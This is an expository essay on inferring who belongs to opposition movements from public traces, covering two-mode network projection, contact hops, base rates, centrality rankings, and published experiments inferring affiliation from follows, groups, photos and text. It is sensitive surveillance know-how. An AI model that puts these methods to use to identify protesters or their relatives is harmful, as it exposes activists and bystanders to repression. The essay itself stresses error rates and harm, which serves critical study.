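# Mapping the membership and association networks of opposition movements from public online traces

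## What a map of an opposition movement contains

A relational map records people and the ties between them, and is used to work out who belongs to a group and what part each person plays in it. Sociologists drew such maps from attendance records long before the internet. Much of the same information is now online, where strangers can read it, in follows, shared channels, tagged photographs, petitions and donor lists. An opposition movement is any organised challenge to the people in power, however loose, whatever its politics and whatever the kind of government. Its members may have reason to fear being mapped, and so may people who have had only passing contact with them.

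### A movement of a dozen people

In an invented example, the governing party of a mid-sized city has cancelled the election for mayor, and a movement called the Lantern Assembly wants it reinstated. Twelve people are connected to the movement. Ada and Boris coordinate it. Carla, Dmitri, Elif and Lina come to the meetings, and the others consider them members. Farid sends money but has never met anyone in the movement. Greta signed the petition at a market stall. Hana, Ada's sister, came to one march to drive Ada home. Ivo covers the movement for a local paper. Jonas votes for the governing party and follows the Assembly's page to argue on it. Kemal runs the café where the Assembly meets and once gave to its fund.

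An outsider knows none of this. The outsider has only the public traces, with a 1 where a trace exists and a 0 where it does not:

| Person | Follows the page | In the open channel | Tagged in a march photo | Signed the petition | On the public donor list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boris | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dmitri | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
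| Elif | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Farid | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Greta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hana | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ivo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jonas | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kemal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lina | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lina's row is empty because she stays off all five. Boris uses a pseudonym in the channel, so even his single mark depends on de-anonymisation, meaning that somebody has linked the account to a named person. Farid, Greta, Hana and Kemal are peripheral members, though calling Hana a member overstates the evidence. Peripheral members are people with few or weak ties to a movement, such as small donors, relatives and people who attended once.

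### From traces to ties

Every 1 in the table is a tie, a recorded link between two people or between a person and a group. A table of people against groups or events is a two-mode network. *The Duality of Persons and Groups* (Breiger, 1974) shows how to calculate ties between people from such a table. The strength of the tie between two people is the number of groups they share. If A is the table, the tie between persons i and j is P(i, j) = Σₖ A(i, k) × A(j, k), which counts the columns where both rows have a 1. Ada scores 4 with Carla, 3 with the reporter Ivo, and 1 with Boris, who runs the movement with her.

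The calculation also tends to connect almost everybody. Breiger applied it to a 1941 study of 18 women and the 14 social events they attended in a town in the American South, and 139 of the 153 possible pairs (91 percent) came out tied, too many to show any grouping. He then dropped the four events that shared at least one guest with every other event. The share of tied pairs fell to 30 percent, and two cliques appeared, close to those an earlier sociologist had found by rearranging the table by hand. Each clique included one extra woman, whom the earlier analysis had called marginal to both. The groups became visible only after Breiger chose which events to count, and the doubtful placements were of people at the edge.

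A map can also start from one person, the seed, and grow outward along ties. Each step along a tie is a hop. In its *Transparency Report* (2016), the US National Security Agency (NSA) defines a telephone number in direct contact with the seed number as one hop away, and a number in contact with that number as two hops away. The relevant law allowed no third hop. If any shared trace counts as a tie, one hop from Ada reaches nine of the other eleven people, a second hop adds Kemal, and no number of hops reaches Lina.

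With real data, a map gets big at the second hop. According to PCLOB, the US oversight board for privacy and civil liberties, 14 court orders in 2018 let the government collect records on more than 19 million phone numbers, most of which presumably belonged to people two hops out. That figure comes from phone records in terrorism cases, so it can't be used to estimate the size of a protest group's map. Still, if a page has thousands of followers, a hop through "follows the same page" would reach more people than a hop through a phone call.

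The map depends heavily on what counts as a tie, and American lawmakers set a stricter standard than most amateurs would. *NSA Privacy Officer Rebecca Richards Explains What Connection Chaining Is* (emptywheel, 2016) quotes a House of Representatives report that ruled out a second hop based on an entry in someone's contact list, a shared wireless router, similar calling patterns or physical proximity between two devices. A tagged photo of a march is largely evidence of proximity, so that rule would have kept Hana off the map.

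### How a map differs from a profile

A map of an opposition movement identifies other people involved, including names that were not in the request, whereas a profile collects information about one person whose name the requester already has.

People can also do less to protect themselves from a map than from a profile. If Ada locks her account, a profile that draws on it contains less, but a map also draws on other people's accounts. *To join or not to join*, by Zheleva and Getoor, gives an invented network of seven people and two interest groups as an example. Three of the people hide a sensitive fact about themselves, but they still appear on their friends' pages and in the groups' lists, which an observer can use to guess the fact. On Facebook and Flickr as the paper describes them, a user could not remove her name from a public group's list without leaving the group.

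Guessing a hidden fact about a person in this way relies on homophily, the tendency of people with similar traits or views to be connected. When the hidden fact is support for a movement, the guess is called affiliation inference, which means estimating from ties or text whether a person belongs to or supports a group when that person hasn't said so.

### The ladder of claims

"Ada is connected to the Lantern Assembly" could mean seven different things, and the evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

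| Claim | What it asserts | Traces that bear on it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of | The person knows the movement exists | Nearly any trace | Little, but the claim is trivial |
| Sympathetic to | The person shares its aims | Petition signature, approving posts | Whether the person signed to please a friend |
| Follows | The person receives its messages | Follow, membership of an open channel | Motive: reporters and opponents follow too |
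| Attends | The person was at an event | Tagged photo, public guest list | Motive, and whether the tag is correct |
| Funds | The person gave money | Public donor list | What the donor thought the money was for |
| Belongs to | The person is a participant, and other participants agree | The person's own statement, a formal roll; several kinds of trace together, indirectly | Whether the participants do agree |
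| Coordinates | The person organises what others do | A named role as organiser or channel administrator; a central place in the network, indirectly | Whether a well-connected person organises anything |

The claims are ordered roughly from those that assert little to those that assert a lot, but one can be true of a person without the others being true. For example, Jonas follows without sympathising, and Farid funds without attending.

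Sympathy with a movement is poor evidence that someone attends its demonstrations. The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* reports a study of the Dutch peace movement by Klandermans and Oegema, in which 74 percent of the people sampled opposed the deployment of cruise missiles and 4 percent went to a large demonstration against it.

Channel membership is only somewhat better. Gundelach and Toubøl (2019), in *High- and Low-Risk Activism*, studied a Danish refugee support movement that had no formal membership, and treated the more than 100,000 people in 310 related Facebook forums as its population. Of the roughly 2,300 who answered their survey, 81 percent had liked or shared posts, 50 percent had signed petitions, 30 percent had gone to demonstrations or events, 5 percent had taken part in civil disobedience, and 2 percent had hidden refugees from the authorities. Respondents were self-selected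 and probably more active than other forum members, so the true shares are likely lower. A map that labeled every forum member as a lawbreaker would therefore be wrong about nearly all of them.

Signatures look firmer because they put a person's name to a demand, but they reflect the signer's acquaintances as well as her opinions. Carpenter (2016), in *Recruitment by Petition*, calls agreement with a petition a "noisy but useful indicator" of whether someone will go on to join, give or canvass. Part of the noise comes from the many people who sign because somebody asked them. A second Dutch study in *Micromobilization* found that 14.8 percent of those who meant to sign a petition against the missiles, and never changed their minds, still did not sign, partly because of weak commitment and partly because they lacked contact with other signers.

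A list of donors' names and amounts would not separate low-risk donations from high-risk ones. In the Danish survey, 53 percent of respondents had collected or donated money, which the researchers class as low-risk, while 7 percent had given financial support to refugees living underground, which they class as high-risk.

"Belongs to" is the hardest claim to establish, because many movements have no membership. Della Porta and Diani (2006), in *Social Movements*, hold that movements strictly speaking have participants rather than members, and that who counts as a participant depends on mutual recognition. They also distinguish movements from coalitions. Both have dense ties and a common opponent, but only a movement's participants share an identity that outlasts the campaign. A map of ties would look much the same for both. Recognition also often happens face to face, where no follow or tag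 records it. Participants in *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (2025) described judging newcomers by whether they were "acting weird", for instance by fidgeting, and some felt shut out by a trusted core who knew each other in person.

There is still a decent case for combining traces instead of relying on one, because Della Porta and Diani describe participation as a series of different acts that together build a sense of belonging. Gundelach and Toubøl found that low-risk and high-risk activity are strongly associated, so Carla, with five marks, is a better guess than Greta, with one. But Ivo has three marks and Boris has one, and no way of adding up the columns corrects their order. Public traces bear directly on following, attending and funding. Claims that someone belongs or coordinates, which are the most likely to get that person arrested, usually need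 a further inference. Guilt by association skips that inference and treats a tie to a group or person as proof of membership, intent or wrongdoing.

Three measures describe how well a map does at any rung. For membership, precision is the share of flagged people who are members. Flagging Ivo, who is not a member, lowers it. Recall is the share of members whom the map flags, and any map drawn from this table has lower recall because it misses Lina. The base rate is the share of members in the population being searched. It is one half among these twelve people and close to zero in the city around them, so it is far harder to search the city without flagging outsiders.

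### Who makes the maps, and why

Security services make these maps to find the people who matter in a network. PCLOB's report on the phone programme includes the argument that chains of contacts can reveal "leaders and critical individuals" who deserve more of an investigator's time, including a go-between nobody had reason to suspect. In the Lantern Assembly, that reasoning might lead a service to Ada, or just as easily to Kemal if the map included visits to his café. As part of transnational repression (a state's pursuit of its critics beyond its borders), a service may also use a map to reach critics abroad or find the relatives they left behind.

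A city police force would have narrower aims, such as learning who called an unannounced march and how many people to expect at the next one. Rivals within an exile community might want to show that a competitor associates with the regime's supporters. A journalist might ask whether someone is paying for a campaign that presents itself as spontaneous. A human rights investigator might trace who was with a missing activist, or which commander was responsible for an attack on a march.

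Scholars map movements to explain them. Gundelach and Toubøl wanted to know why some sympathisers take risks and others do not, and asked forum administrators for permission before posting their survey. Della Porta and Diani suggest mapping the links among the right-wing and paramilitary organisations that the Nazi party grew out of, to show how a loose network became a party with formal membership criteria. Few people would object to either project, and the second fully qualifies as a map of an opposition movement.

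Movements also map themselves. Carpenter argues that a petition gives its organisers a database of possible supporters, and that canvassers may ask each signer who else would sign, which is effectively a hop. Rulers have long understood the value of such lists. In 1661 the English Crown restricted the number of names a petition could carry. Today a movement may map itself for protection. One group in the UK climate study used separate services for advertising protests, managing donations and forming small private groups. An organiser can check whether that separation holds by mapping her own group's public traces.

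All of these people could work from the same table. Ada might draw it up to warn Hana about the photograph, and a security officer might draw up an identical one to decide whom to question. This leaves the questions of how far anyone can trust such a map, especially about the people at its edge, and how an AI assistant should treat a request for one when it can rarely check the purpose.

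## Models of how ties reveal membership, and how they mislead

A map of ties can reveal something about a person who has disclosed nothing, because people's acquaintances tend to resemble them. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviews research on this tendency, called homophily, in ties of every type, including marriage, friendship, work, advice and shared group membership. It reports that race and ethnicity create the strongest divides, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order. Anyone who infers a person's politics from their ties may therefore be detecting age or religion and guessing the politics from that.

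*Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that sociologists distinguish status homophily, which rests on traits such as age, race and education, from value homophily, which rests on shared beliefs, attitudes and behaviour. Inferring affiliation requires value homophily, or a status trait that correlates with support for the movement.

Ties can line up with politics even when nobody chooses friends for political reasons. Suppose a town has two districts of 1,000 people each, and everyone's friends live in their own district. A movement has the support of 60 percent of people in the north and 10 percent in the south, but within each district people ignore politics when they make friends. On average, 53 percent of a supporter's friends will still be supporters, compared with 25 percent of a non-supporter's friends. *Social Learning with Endogenous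 Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (2026) proves a general version of this effect, called "incidental homophily". If people mix only with others who share one trait, and that trait is distributed differently in two groups, the network will also show homophily by group.

In this town, an observer who guessed people's politics from their friends would beat chance, but only because friends indicate which district a person lives in. The 400 northerners who don't support the movement have the same mix of friends as the 600 who do. Suppose everyone's friends match the district average, and the observer flags people whose friends are mostly supporters. The observer would then flag all 1,000 northerners and miss all 100 southern supporters. Precision would be 60 percent and recall 86 percent, which are respectable figures, but flagging everyone with a northern address would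 produce the same list.

### The two-mode calculation by hand

Homophily concerns ties between people, but many public traces tie people to groups, so a mapper has to convert these into ties between people. In an example with four people and three groups, A belongs to groups 1 and 2, B to groups 1 and 3, and C to groups 2 and 3, while D turned up only once, at group 3.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
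|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The transpose is the same table turned on its side, with the groups as rows and the people as columns. Multiplying the table by its transpose applies Breiger's formula to every pair of people at once. For B and D that gives (1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1. For A and D it gives (1 × 0) + (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 0. The result is a table of people against people:

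| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal counts each person's own groups, and the other cells show ties. Attending once gave D ties to both B and C, each as strong as any other tie in the table. D also has as many ties as A, who belongs to two groups.

Big groups make this much worse. A group of n people produces n(n − 1)/2 ties, so an open channel with 20,000 followers would produce about 200 million, most of them presumably between strangers.

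The conversion also loses information. A, B and C have no group in common, since each pair shares a different one, while B, C and D all belong to group 3. The two trios look identical in the second table. A mapper can keep the distinction by recording each group as a single link that joins all its members. Mathematicians call a network of such links a hypergraph. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, extend the study of homophily to hypergraphs and discuss the limits of the usual measures.

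### Finding Paul Revere

In June 2013, during a public argument about governments collecting metadata, the sociologist Kieran Healy published *Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere*, a spoof intelligence memo dated London, 1772. It uses a table of 254 people and seven organisations in revolutionary Boston, compiled by the historian David Hackett Fischer. Healy (2013) multiplied the table by its transpose, as above, and calculated who was central. The memo's fictional analyst knows nothing of anyone's letters, conversations or beliefs.

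Healy used three measures. Betweenness is roughly the number of shortest paths between other people that pass through a given person. Paul Revere, the silversmith famous for his midnight ride in 1775, had the highest score at 3,839, followed by Thomas Urann with 2,185 and Joseph Warren, who sent Revere on the ride, with 1,817. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to ties with people who are themselves central. Revere came fourth on it, with 0.99 against 1.00 for three other men. He came first again on Bonacich power centrality, a more sophisticated related measure.

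Samuel Adams, one of the best-known leaders of the revolution, belonged to four of the seven groups but appears in none of the three top tens. This is probably because his groups shared many members, so he was seldom the only route between them. Revere belonged to St Andrew's Lodge, a Masonic lodge. In Healy's published table, it shared few members with the political groups and none with the Boston Committee. A man who belonged to the lodge and to a political group or two would therefore score very high on betweenness.

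The exercise established that a list of memberships alone can identify someone who bridges separate circles. Han's fuller analysis, *The Other Ride of Paul Revere* (2009), supports this, describing Revere and Warren as "bridges par excellence" who connected disparate parts of the movement. The exercise didn't establish that the most central person leads, as Adams's absence shows. Nor did it test whether ties reveal membership, because all 254 people in the table were already on at least one of the lists, leaving no outsiders whom the analyst could flag by mistake. Healy's readers also knew whose name to look for. Two days after the post, in *Following up on Paul Revere* (2013), Healy described it as neither serious history nor serious network analysis.

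The data were also unusually tidy. Durusau (2013), replying to Healy, pointed out that Revere never appears in this table as "P. Revere" or "Revoire". Wolfram Data Repository's *Paul Revere's Social Network in Colonial Boston* dates the memberships from 1762 to 1775, so two men may be tied in the table without ever having been in the same group at the same time. The Boston Tea Party is one of the seven columns, but it took place more than a year after the date on the memo.

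### Who decides where the movement ends

*Mr. Adjutant Daws & the Sergeants* (2019), a post on the history blog Boston 1775, argues that Fischer's data are seriously flawed, largely because of how the seven columns were chosen. It objects that the data include St Andrew's Lodge, which Revere and Warren helped to lead and which had no overt political purpose, but leave out Boston's other lodge, its churches and its military units. Records survive for the North End's political caucus but not for similar caucuses in the South End and the middle of town, which favours men who lived near Revere. Two other lists date from decades after the events and favour men whose descendants remembered them.

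The blog post is about William Dawes, who, as adjutant of the town's militia regiment, must have known all the officers and most of the men, but the table has no column for the militia. The blogger still thinks Fischer was right about the importance of Revere's and Warren's networks. *Freemasonry In Revolutionary Boston* (Schwartz, 2021) also faults this evidence, because Fischer's claim that Freemasons were not over-represented among the revolutionaries rests entirely on one lodge's membership list from 1762.

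Analysts call this the boundary problem. The mapper chooses who and what to include, and that choice can determine the result even when nobody's behaviour changes. If the mapper drops group 3 from the four-person example, D loses both ties and disappears from the map, while A, who had fewer ties than B or C, now has more than either. If the mapper instead adds a fourth group, such as an evening class that A and D both attend, all four people have three ties each and D is no longer at the edge.

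A mapper can choose sensibly which groups to include. Breiger left out the social events that connected everybody, and a mapper could leave out channels so large that sharing one means nothing. But a loose movement has no membership roll to check the choice against, and a mapper who already suspects someone can usually find a group whose inclusion puts that person near the centre.

### Why most people on a list may be outsiders

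The boundary also sets the base rate, which affects precision more than most people expect. Suppose a city of 1,000,000 people contains 1,000 members of a movement, and a method flags 90 percent of the members and, wrongly, 5 percent of everyone else. (Both rates are invented, not measured on real platforms.) A mapper applies the method first to the whole city and then to the 20,000 followers of the movement's channel, 800 of whom are members.

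| | Whole city | Channel followers |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Members among them | 1,000 | 800 |
| Members flagged | 900 | 720 |
| Outsiders flagged | 49,950 | 960 |
| Precision | about 1.8% | about 43% |

The method has the same recall and false-positive rate in both columns, but its precision differs because members make up 0.1 percent of the city and 4 percent of the channel. Precision is rb ÷ (rb + f(1 − b)), where r is recall, f is the share of outsiders wrongly flagged and b is the base rate. When b is tiny, precision is high only if f is tiny too. To reach 90 percent precision in the city, the method could flag only about one outsider in 10,000, instead of one in 20.

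A police force that treated the city list as a membership roll would question more than 55 outsiders for every member. The channel list is far better but still contains more outsiders than members. If the channel's 800 members are among the city's 1,000, the list also misses 80 members in the channel and 200 who never joined it, so its recall is 90 percent for the channel but 72 percent for the whole movement.

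A person on the city list is about 18 times as likely to be a member as a random resident, so an investigator could fairly argue that the list is still useful for deciding whom to look at more closely. This assumes that somebody does look more closely and that the scrutiny itself does no harm. Neither assumption is safe when the list is of a government's opponents.

A second method would help if its errors were independent of the first method's. If it had the same error rates, flagging only the people both methods pick out would leave 810 members and about 2,500 outsiders, raising precision in the city to roughly 24 percent. But traces tend to mislead for the same reason. Ivo has three marks in the Lantern Assembly's table, all because he reports on the movement, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence.

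A mapper can also set a stricter threshold, but *The Use of Structures in Communication Networks to Track Membership*, which concerns terrorist groups, warns that very tight selection rules may leave actual terrorists undetected. Someone who fears a bombing will accept wrongly flagging many people to avoid missing one terrorist, but this is much harder to justify when the people on the list have organised a march.

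### How fast a map grows

This kind of network analysis typically starts with a few known or suspected people and adds their past and present contacts. If everyone has 50 ties and each tie leads to someone new, the first hop from one starting person reaches 50 people, the second adds 2,500 and the third adds 125,000.

In a city with 1,000 members, the second hop adds at least 1,500 outsiders, even if it also adds every member. At the third hop, members can make up at most 0.8 percent of the people added. The American phone programme's ban on a third hop would limit this map to 2,550 people instead of 127,550.

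Real maps grow more slowly because friends have friends in common. If half of each person's ties lead back to people already on the map, the second hop adds 1,250 people and the third 31,250. In a hamlet of 51 people who all know each other, the second hop adds nobody. Most places are somewhere in between. *When Does Repression Work?* (Siegel 2011) represents cities and suburbs as a network in which people's circles overlap heavily, but some people also have "weak ties" to others who are socially distant. The overlap slows the map's growth, while each weak tie extends the map into a new circle.

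Homophily probably increases the overlap, so the first hop or two from a committed member may stay largely within the movement. Hubs have the opposite effect. If following the same channel counts as a tie, a mapper who starts from one follower of a channel with 20,000 followers reaches the other 19,999 in one hop.

### Ties that nobody can see

These calculations assume that the ties can be found. Krebs (2002), in *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, tried to map the network behind the September 11, 2001, attacks from newspaper reports and ran into three problems that Malcolm Sparrow had described in earlier work on criminal networks: missing people and ties, uncertainty about whom to include, and ties that strengthen and fade over time.

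Krebs first mapped the 19 hijackers of September 11 using the ties they had formed by living or training together. Only 16 percent of the possible ties existed, and the average path between two hijackers was 4.75 steps, which is very long for so small a group. Some men on the same flight were more than two steps apart. When Krebs added six short-lived ties from documented meetings, the average path dropped to 2.79 steps, so anyone who had mapped the group between meetings would have seen a different network. The strongest ties came from school, family and training camps years before. They were almost never active in the United States, so an observer would have seen them as weak or absent.

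The rankings were just as unstable. Krebs extended the map to 37 people by including the hijackers' direct contacts. Mohamed Atta, by then widely regarded as the ringleader, ranked first on number of ties and on closeness (how few steps separate a person from everyone else), but another hijacker beat him on betweenness. Krebs concluded that the scores did not necessarily confirm Atta as leader, since finding one new person or tie can change who ranks first. Yet in a 2002 paper, quoted by Connor in *Run the program, join the dots and find the terrorist*, Krebs ranked Atta first on all three measures and wrote that they "support his leader status". The discrepancy did little harm because investigators already knew who Atta was, but with an unknown group it would determine whom they suspected.

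Krebs also had the advantage of working backwards from 19 known names. He warned that contact with a terrorist does not prove guilt, though it does invite investigation. After several stories he had found about a cell in Detroit proved false within a week, he became more careful about which reports justified adding a tie.

Unlike a terrorist cell, a protest movement usually wants strangers to join, so the ties missing from its public traces are unevenly spread. Followers, signers and people in photographs leave traces because the movement invites them to, while organisers with something to fear have reason to leave few. In the Lantern Assembly, Jonas, who only comes to argue, leaves as many traces as Boris, who coordinates it.

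### Watching a few to expose many

A small amount of surveillance can reveal a lot about people who aren't hiding. Nagaraja (2010), in *The impact of unlinkability on adversarial community detection*, studied email between 1,133 people in two university departments. He treated the smaller department, with 302 people, as a community that wanted to keep its membership private. The simulated observer could watch only some people, but saw everyone they exchanged messages with. An algorithm then looked for sets of people with more ties among themselves than chance would produce.

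Nagaraja compared an observer who knew the whole network in advance, and so could pick the best people to watch, with one who knew only how much email each person handled.

| Share of people watched | Community identified, choosing by email volume | Community identified, choosing with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 45% | 48% |
| 28% | 58% | 95% |
| 38% | 86% | 100% |

Eight percent of the network is about 91 people, and 45 percent of the community is about 136, so the observer identified at least 45 people from their colleagues' correspondence, without watching them directly. But the observer who relied on email volume had to watch almost 80 percent of the network to identify 99 percent of the community. Nagaraja inferred that, in the short run, government surveillance budgets were more likely to damage privacy than to uncover hardened cells.

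The identification was also easy to disrupt. When random members of the community formed ties with popular people outside it, increasing the community's ties by about 1 percent, the algorithm misplaced 78 percent of them. A movement could form such ties deliberately to protect itself, but a few chance friendships with outsiders might also distort a map badly.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to a political movement. Colleagues in a department email each other constantly, and the observer had access to private correspondence instead of public traces. Nagaraja also cautions that the results may not hold in larger networks, and he excludes covert groups from the model. The finding that seems likely to carry over is that a person's own discretion offers limited protection when her contacts are visible.

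### When a map helps to break a movement

Even an accurate map might not help a government suppress a movement. Siegel simulated 1,000 people who repeatedly decide whether to join a protest or some other collective action. Person i takes part at time t if bᵢ + cᵢ,ₜ > 0. The term b is the person's own motivation, which includes conviction and the cost of missing work. The term c is the influence of their contacts, which starts at −1 and rises towards 0 as more of them take part. If a steady share p of the contacts takes part, c settles at −(1 − p), so somebody with b = 0.4 joins once more than 60 percent of their contacts have. People with b above 1 always take part, and people with b at or below 0 never do.

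In the model, the government represses a movement by imprisoning, exiling or killing participants, which removes them from the network. It chooses them either at random or by starting with those who have the most ties, and only the second method requires anything like a map. Siegel illustrates the difference with seven friends, one of whom is determined to protest. If all seven know each other, she soon draws in others, who can keep each other going after her arrest. If the other six know only her, her arrest ends the protest at once. If the government instead made arrests at random in that second case, it would probably take several of the six first, and the rest would carry on.

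The large simulations support this. Where a few opinion leaders hold most of the ties and disagree about the cause, targeted removal sharply reduces participation even at a slow pace, while random removal has little effect. Where the leaders all support the cause, participation survives targeting unless the repression is extremely harsh. In the networks that represent suburbs and villages, where nobody has many more ties than anyone else, targeting works no better than random removal. Repression can also backfire when people get angry at losing a contact. When Siegel added a little of this anger to the opinion-leader network, participation increased threefold under slow removal and sixfold under fast removal.

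Other modelling gives a government less reason to study the core of a movement in detail. In the simulations in *Social Networks, Protest, and Repression*, mass mobilisation depends on how connections are distributed across the population, but not on how dense or clustered the first protesters' network is.

The government in Siegel's model of targeted repression also knows exactly who has the most ties, which Krebs could not establish even after the event. A government with a poor map would arrest people more or less at random while believing it was arresting leaders. An officer who worked down the Lantern Assembly's table by number of traces would start with Carla, who doesn't coordinate anything.

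## Experiments that infer affiliation from follows, groups, photos and text

The city example used invented error rates. Researchers have been measuring real ones since the late 2000s, mostly on platforms that worked differently from today's. In a typical experiment, they take a fact they already know about each person, such as country or party, hide it from a program, and have the program guess it from the person's ties or writing. The program's score means little without a baseline, which is usually the score from giving everyone the most common answer.

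### Friends and groups

Zheleva and Getoor took 9,179 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr, from 55 countries, treated a random half as private, and tried to infer their countries. They did the same with the political views of 965 first-year students at a small college, whose Facebook profiles listed them as liberal, moderate, conservative, libertarian, apathetic or something else.

| Method | Country (Flickr) | Political views (Facebook) |
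|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the commonest answer | 27.7% | 56.5% |
| Copy the majority of the person's friends | 28.4% | 57.6% |
| Learn which particular friends are telling | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| Learn which particular groups are telling | 63.5% | 45.2% |

On Flickr, copying the majority of someone's friends hardly beat the baseline, because only 23.5 percent of friendships linked people from the same country. Homophily by country was too weak to use. A program that learned which individual friends were telling did much better, and one that learned which groups were telling did better still.

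Zheleva and Getoor improved the group method further by filtering the groups. They scored each group by its entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the group's members who come from country i. A group whose members all come from one country scores 0, a 90–10 split between two countries scores 0.47, and an even split scores 1. When they kept only groups that scored below 0.5 and had enough public members, accuracy rose to 83.6 percent, but the method could then predict a country for only about half of the private users. One informative group had the obscure name "::PONX::", the title of a Mexican magazine. From it, the researchers concluded that a user who claimed to be from all over the world was most likely from Mexico.

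They also tried converting shared groups into ties between people. The average user went from 142 ties to 7,239, out of a possible 9,178, and accuracy fell from 63.5 to 46.3 percent. The conversion evidently loses useful information on a real platform, as it did in the four-person example.

Zheleva and Getoor use the term "group membership disclosure" for an outsider learning that a person belongs to a group relevant to a sensitive fact. On Flickr, group membership was a clue to something else, but with an opposition movement it may be the sensitive fact itself, and a public member list then reveals it without any program. The method stopped working when private users stayed out of the homogeneous groups, so they advise people who care about privacy to consider what kind of groups they join. That advice is hard to follow for someone who wants to support a movement, since the movement's own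 channel is likely to be one of the most homogeneous groups.

No method predicted students' politics meaningfully better than calling every student liberal, and the group method did worse. The simpler task of telling liberals from everyone else reached only 61.8 percent. These results are weak evidence about political channels, though, because the Facebook data contained no real groups, so the researchers used favourite books, music and films instead. Zheleva and Getoor also suspected that the task was unsound, citing research that found most Americans to be neither consistently liberal nor consistently conservative.

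Follows of politicians and newspapers look like better evidence. In *Privacy leakages about political beliefs through analysis of Twitter followers*, Briola, Drosatos and colleagues (2018) collected the accounts of Greek politicians and news media, along with their followers. They predicted which politicians a user would follow, either from the politicians that the user's own followers followed or from the news media that the user followed. Both methods worked well enough for them to warn of significant privacy leaks. But the program only predicted follows from other follows, and treating a follow as agreement was an assumption. Jonas follows the Lantern Assembly's page to argue on it, yet predicting that follow would still be scored as a success.

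### People who shared nothing

Other people may have left traces of Lina even though she left none herself. *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (2018) points out that online networks can draw on data from other services, for example by gathering contact lists through phone apps. These lists can include people who never signed up.

Garcia (2017), in *Leaking Privacy and Shadow Profiles in Online Social Networks*, used data from a social network that had since closed to retrace its growth. At each stage, he tried to predict the relationship status and sexual orientation of people who hadn't yet joined, using only what existing members had shared. The predictions improved as the network grew and as its members disclosed more of their contacts. He could only test predictions about people who eventually joined, because he had no data to check the others against. Someone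 who stays away on principle, as Lina does, may be harder to predict.

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2019) make a broader claim in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*. They estimated that the posts of a Twitter user's contacts alone provide about 95 percent of the achievable accuracy in predicting what the user writes. Eight or nine contacts were enough to match the accuracy available from the user's own past posts. These figures are upper limits for any program, not the results of a working one, and they concern predicting words rather than membership. If Lina's friends talk about the cancelled election all day, she probably does too, but so do plenty of people who belong to no group.

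### Being in the same place, or the same photograph

*Inferring social ties from geographic coincidences* (Crandall et al., 2010) estimated how likely two people are to know each other if they have repeatedly been near the same place at about the same time. The study used public Flickr photographs tagged with a time and location, and compared the results with the friendships listed on the site. Two random users were almost never friends, but a handful of coincidences in different places made friendship very likely.

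The different places matter because most people at a march are strangers, so one photograph from it is almost no evidence of who knows whom. Repeated coincidences would separate Ada and Dmitri, who keep turning up together, from people who came once. They would also tie Ivo to the organisers, because he is a reporter who attends the same events. And they would tie Hana to Ada very strongly, because they are sisters and meet in many places for reasons unrelated to the election.

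Photo tags record joint appearance more directly. Pesce and colleagues (2012) studied tags on Facebook and found that they helped predict some, but not all, of the private attributes tested. A tag is somebody else's claim about who is in the picture, so Hana can end up on the map because a stranger labelled a photograph, correctly or not.

### Vocal users and ordinary ones

By 2013, several papers had reported accuracy above 90 percent in telling Democrats from Republicans on Twitter. Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, argue that the choice of test subjects inflated these figures. Earlier studies, including one Ruths co-wrote, had relied on politicians, people who registered under political groups in Twitter directories, and people who named their politics in their profiles. Cohen and Ruths ran a standard classifier, a program that learns to sort people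 from labelled examples, on three sets of American users.

| Users | Share belonging to the larger party | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 397 politicians | 51% | 91% |
| 1,837 people who state their politics in their profile | 53% | 84% |
| 262 people who discuss politics but state no allegiance | 60% | 68% |

The middle column shows the score from always guessing the larger party. The classifier beat that baseline by 40 points on politicians, 31 on declared partisans, and only 8 on people who discuss politics without declaring a side.

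Even those people's politics were unusually easy to identify. Cohen and Ruths started with 10,000 random American users whose profiles mentioned no party. They used hashtags that both parties favoured about equally to pick out up to ten political tweets per user, then paid five people to judge each user's side. They kept a user only if at least three of the five agreed, which left about 3 percent of the 10,000. Nobody knows how well the classifier would have done on the rest, because most of them had said nothing that could be used to check its answers.

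Accuracy drops largely because of differences in vocabulary. The hashtag #obamacare ranked fifth among politicians and 4,113th among the undeclared users. Republican and Democratic politicians shared 37 percent of their topics, while undeclared Republicans and Democrats shared 61 percent. A classifier trained on one set of users scored only 54 to 72 percent on the others. The paper describes these results as worse than a coin toss, although all of them are above 50 percent.

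Most of these errors affect a movement's peripheral members. Suppose 100 of a channel's 1,000 followers post about politics constantly and 900 rarely do. A program that is right about 91 percent of the vocal followers and 68 percent of the others will misjudge 9 vocal people and 288 quiet ones. If its developers tested it only on people who had declared a position, and whose views were therefore already known, they would still report 91 percent accuracy.

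The classifier also had only two possible outputs. That's tolerable for people who discuss American politics, but most people near a movement are neither supporters nor opponents. Hana, for example, gave her sister a lift. A program that has to put her on one side will rely on something irrelevant, and its output will look the same as its output for Carla.

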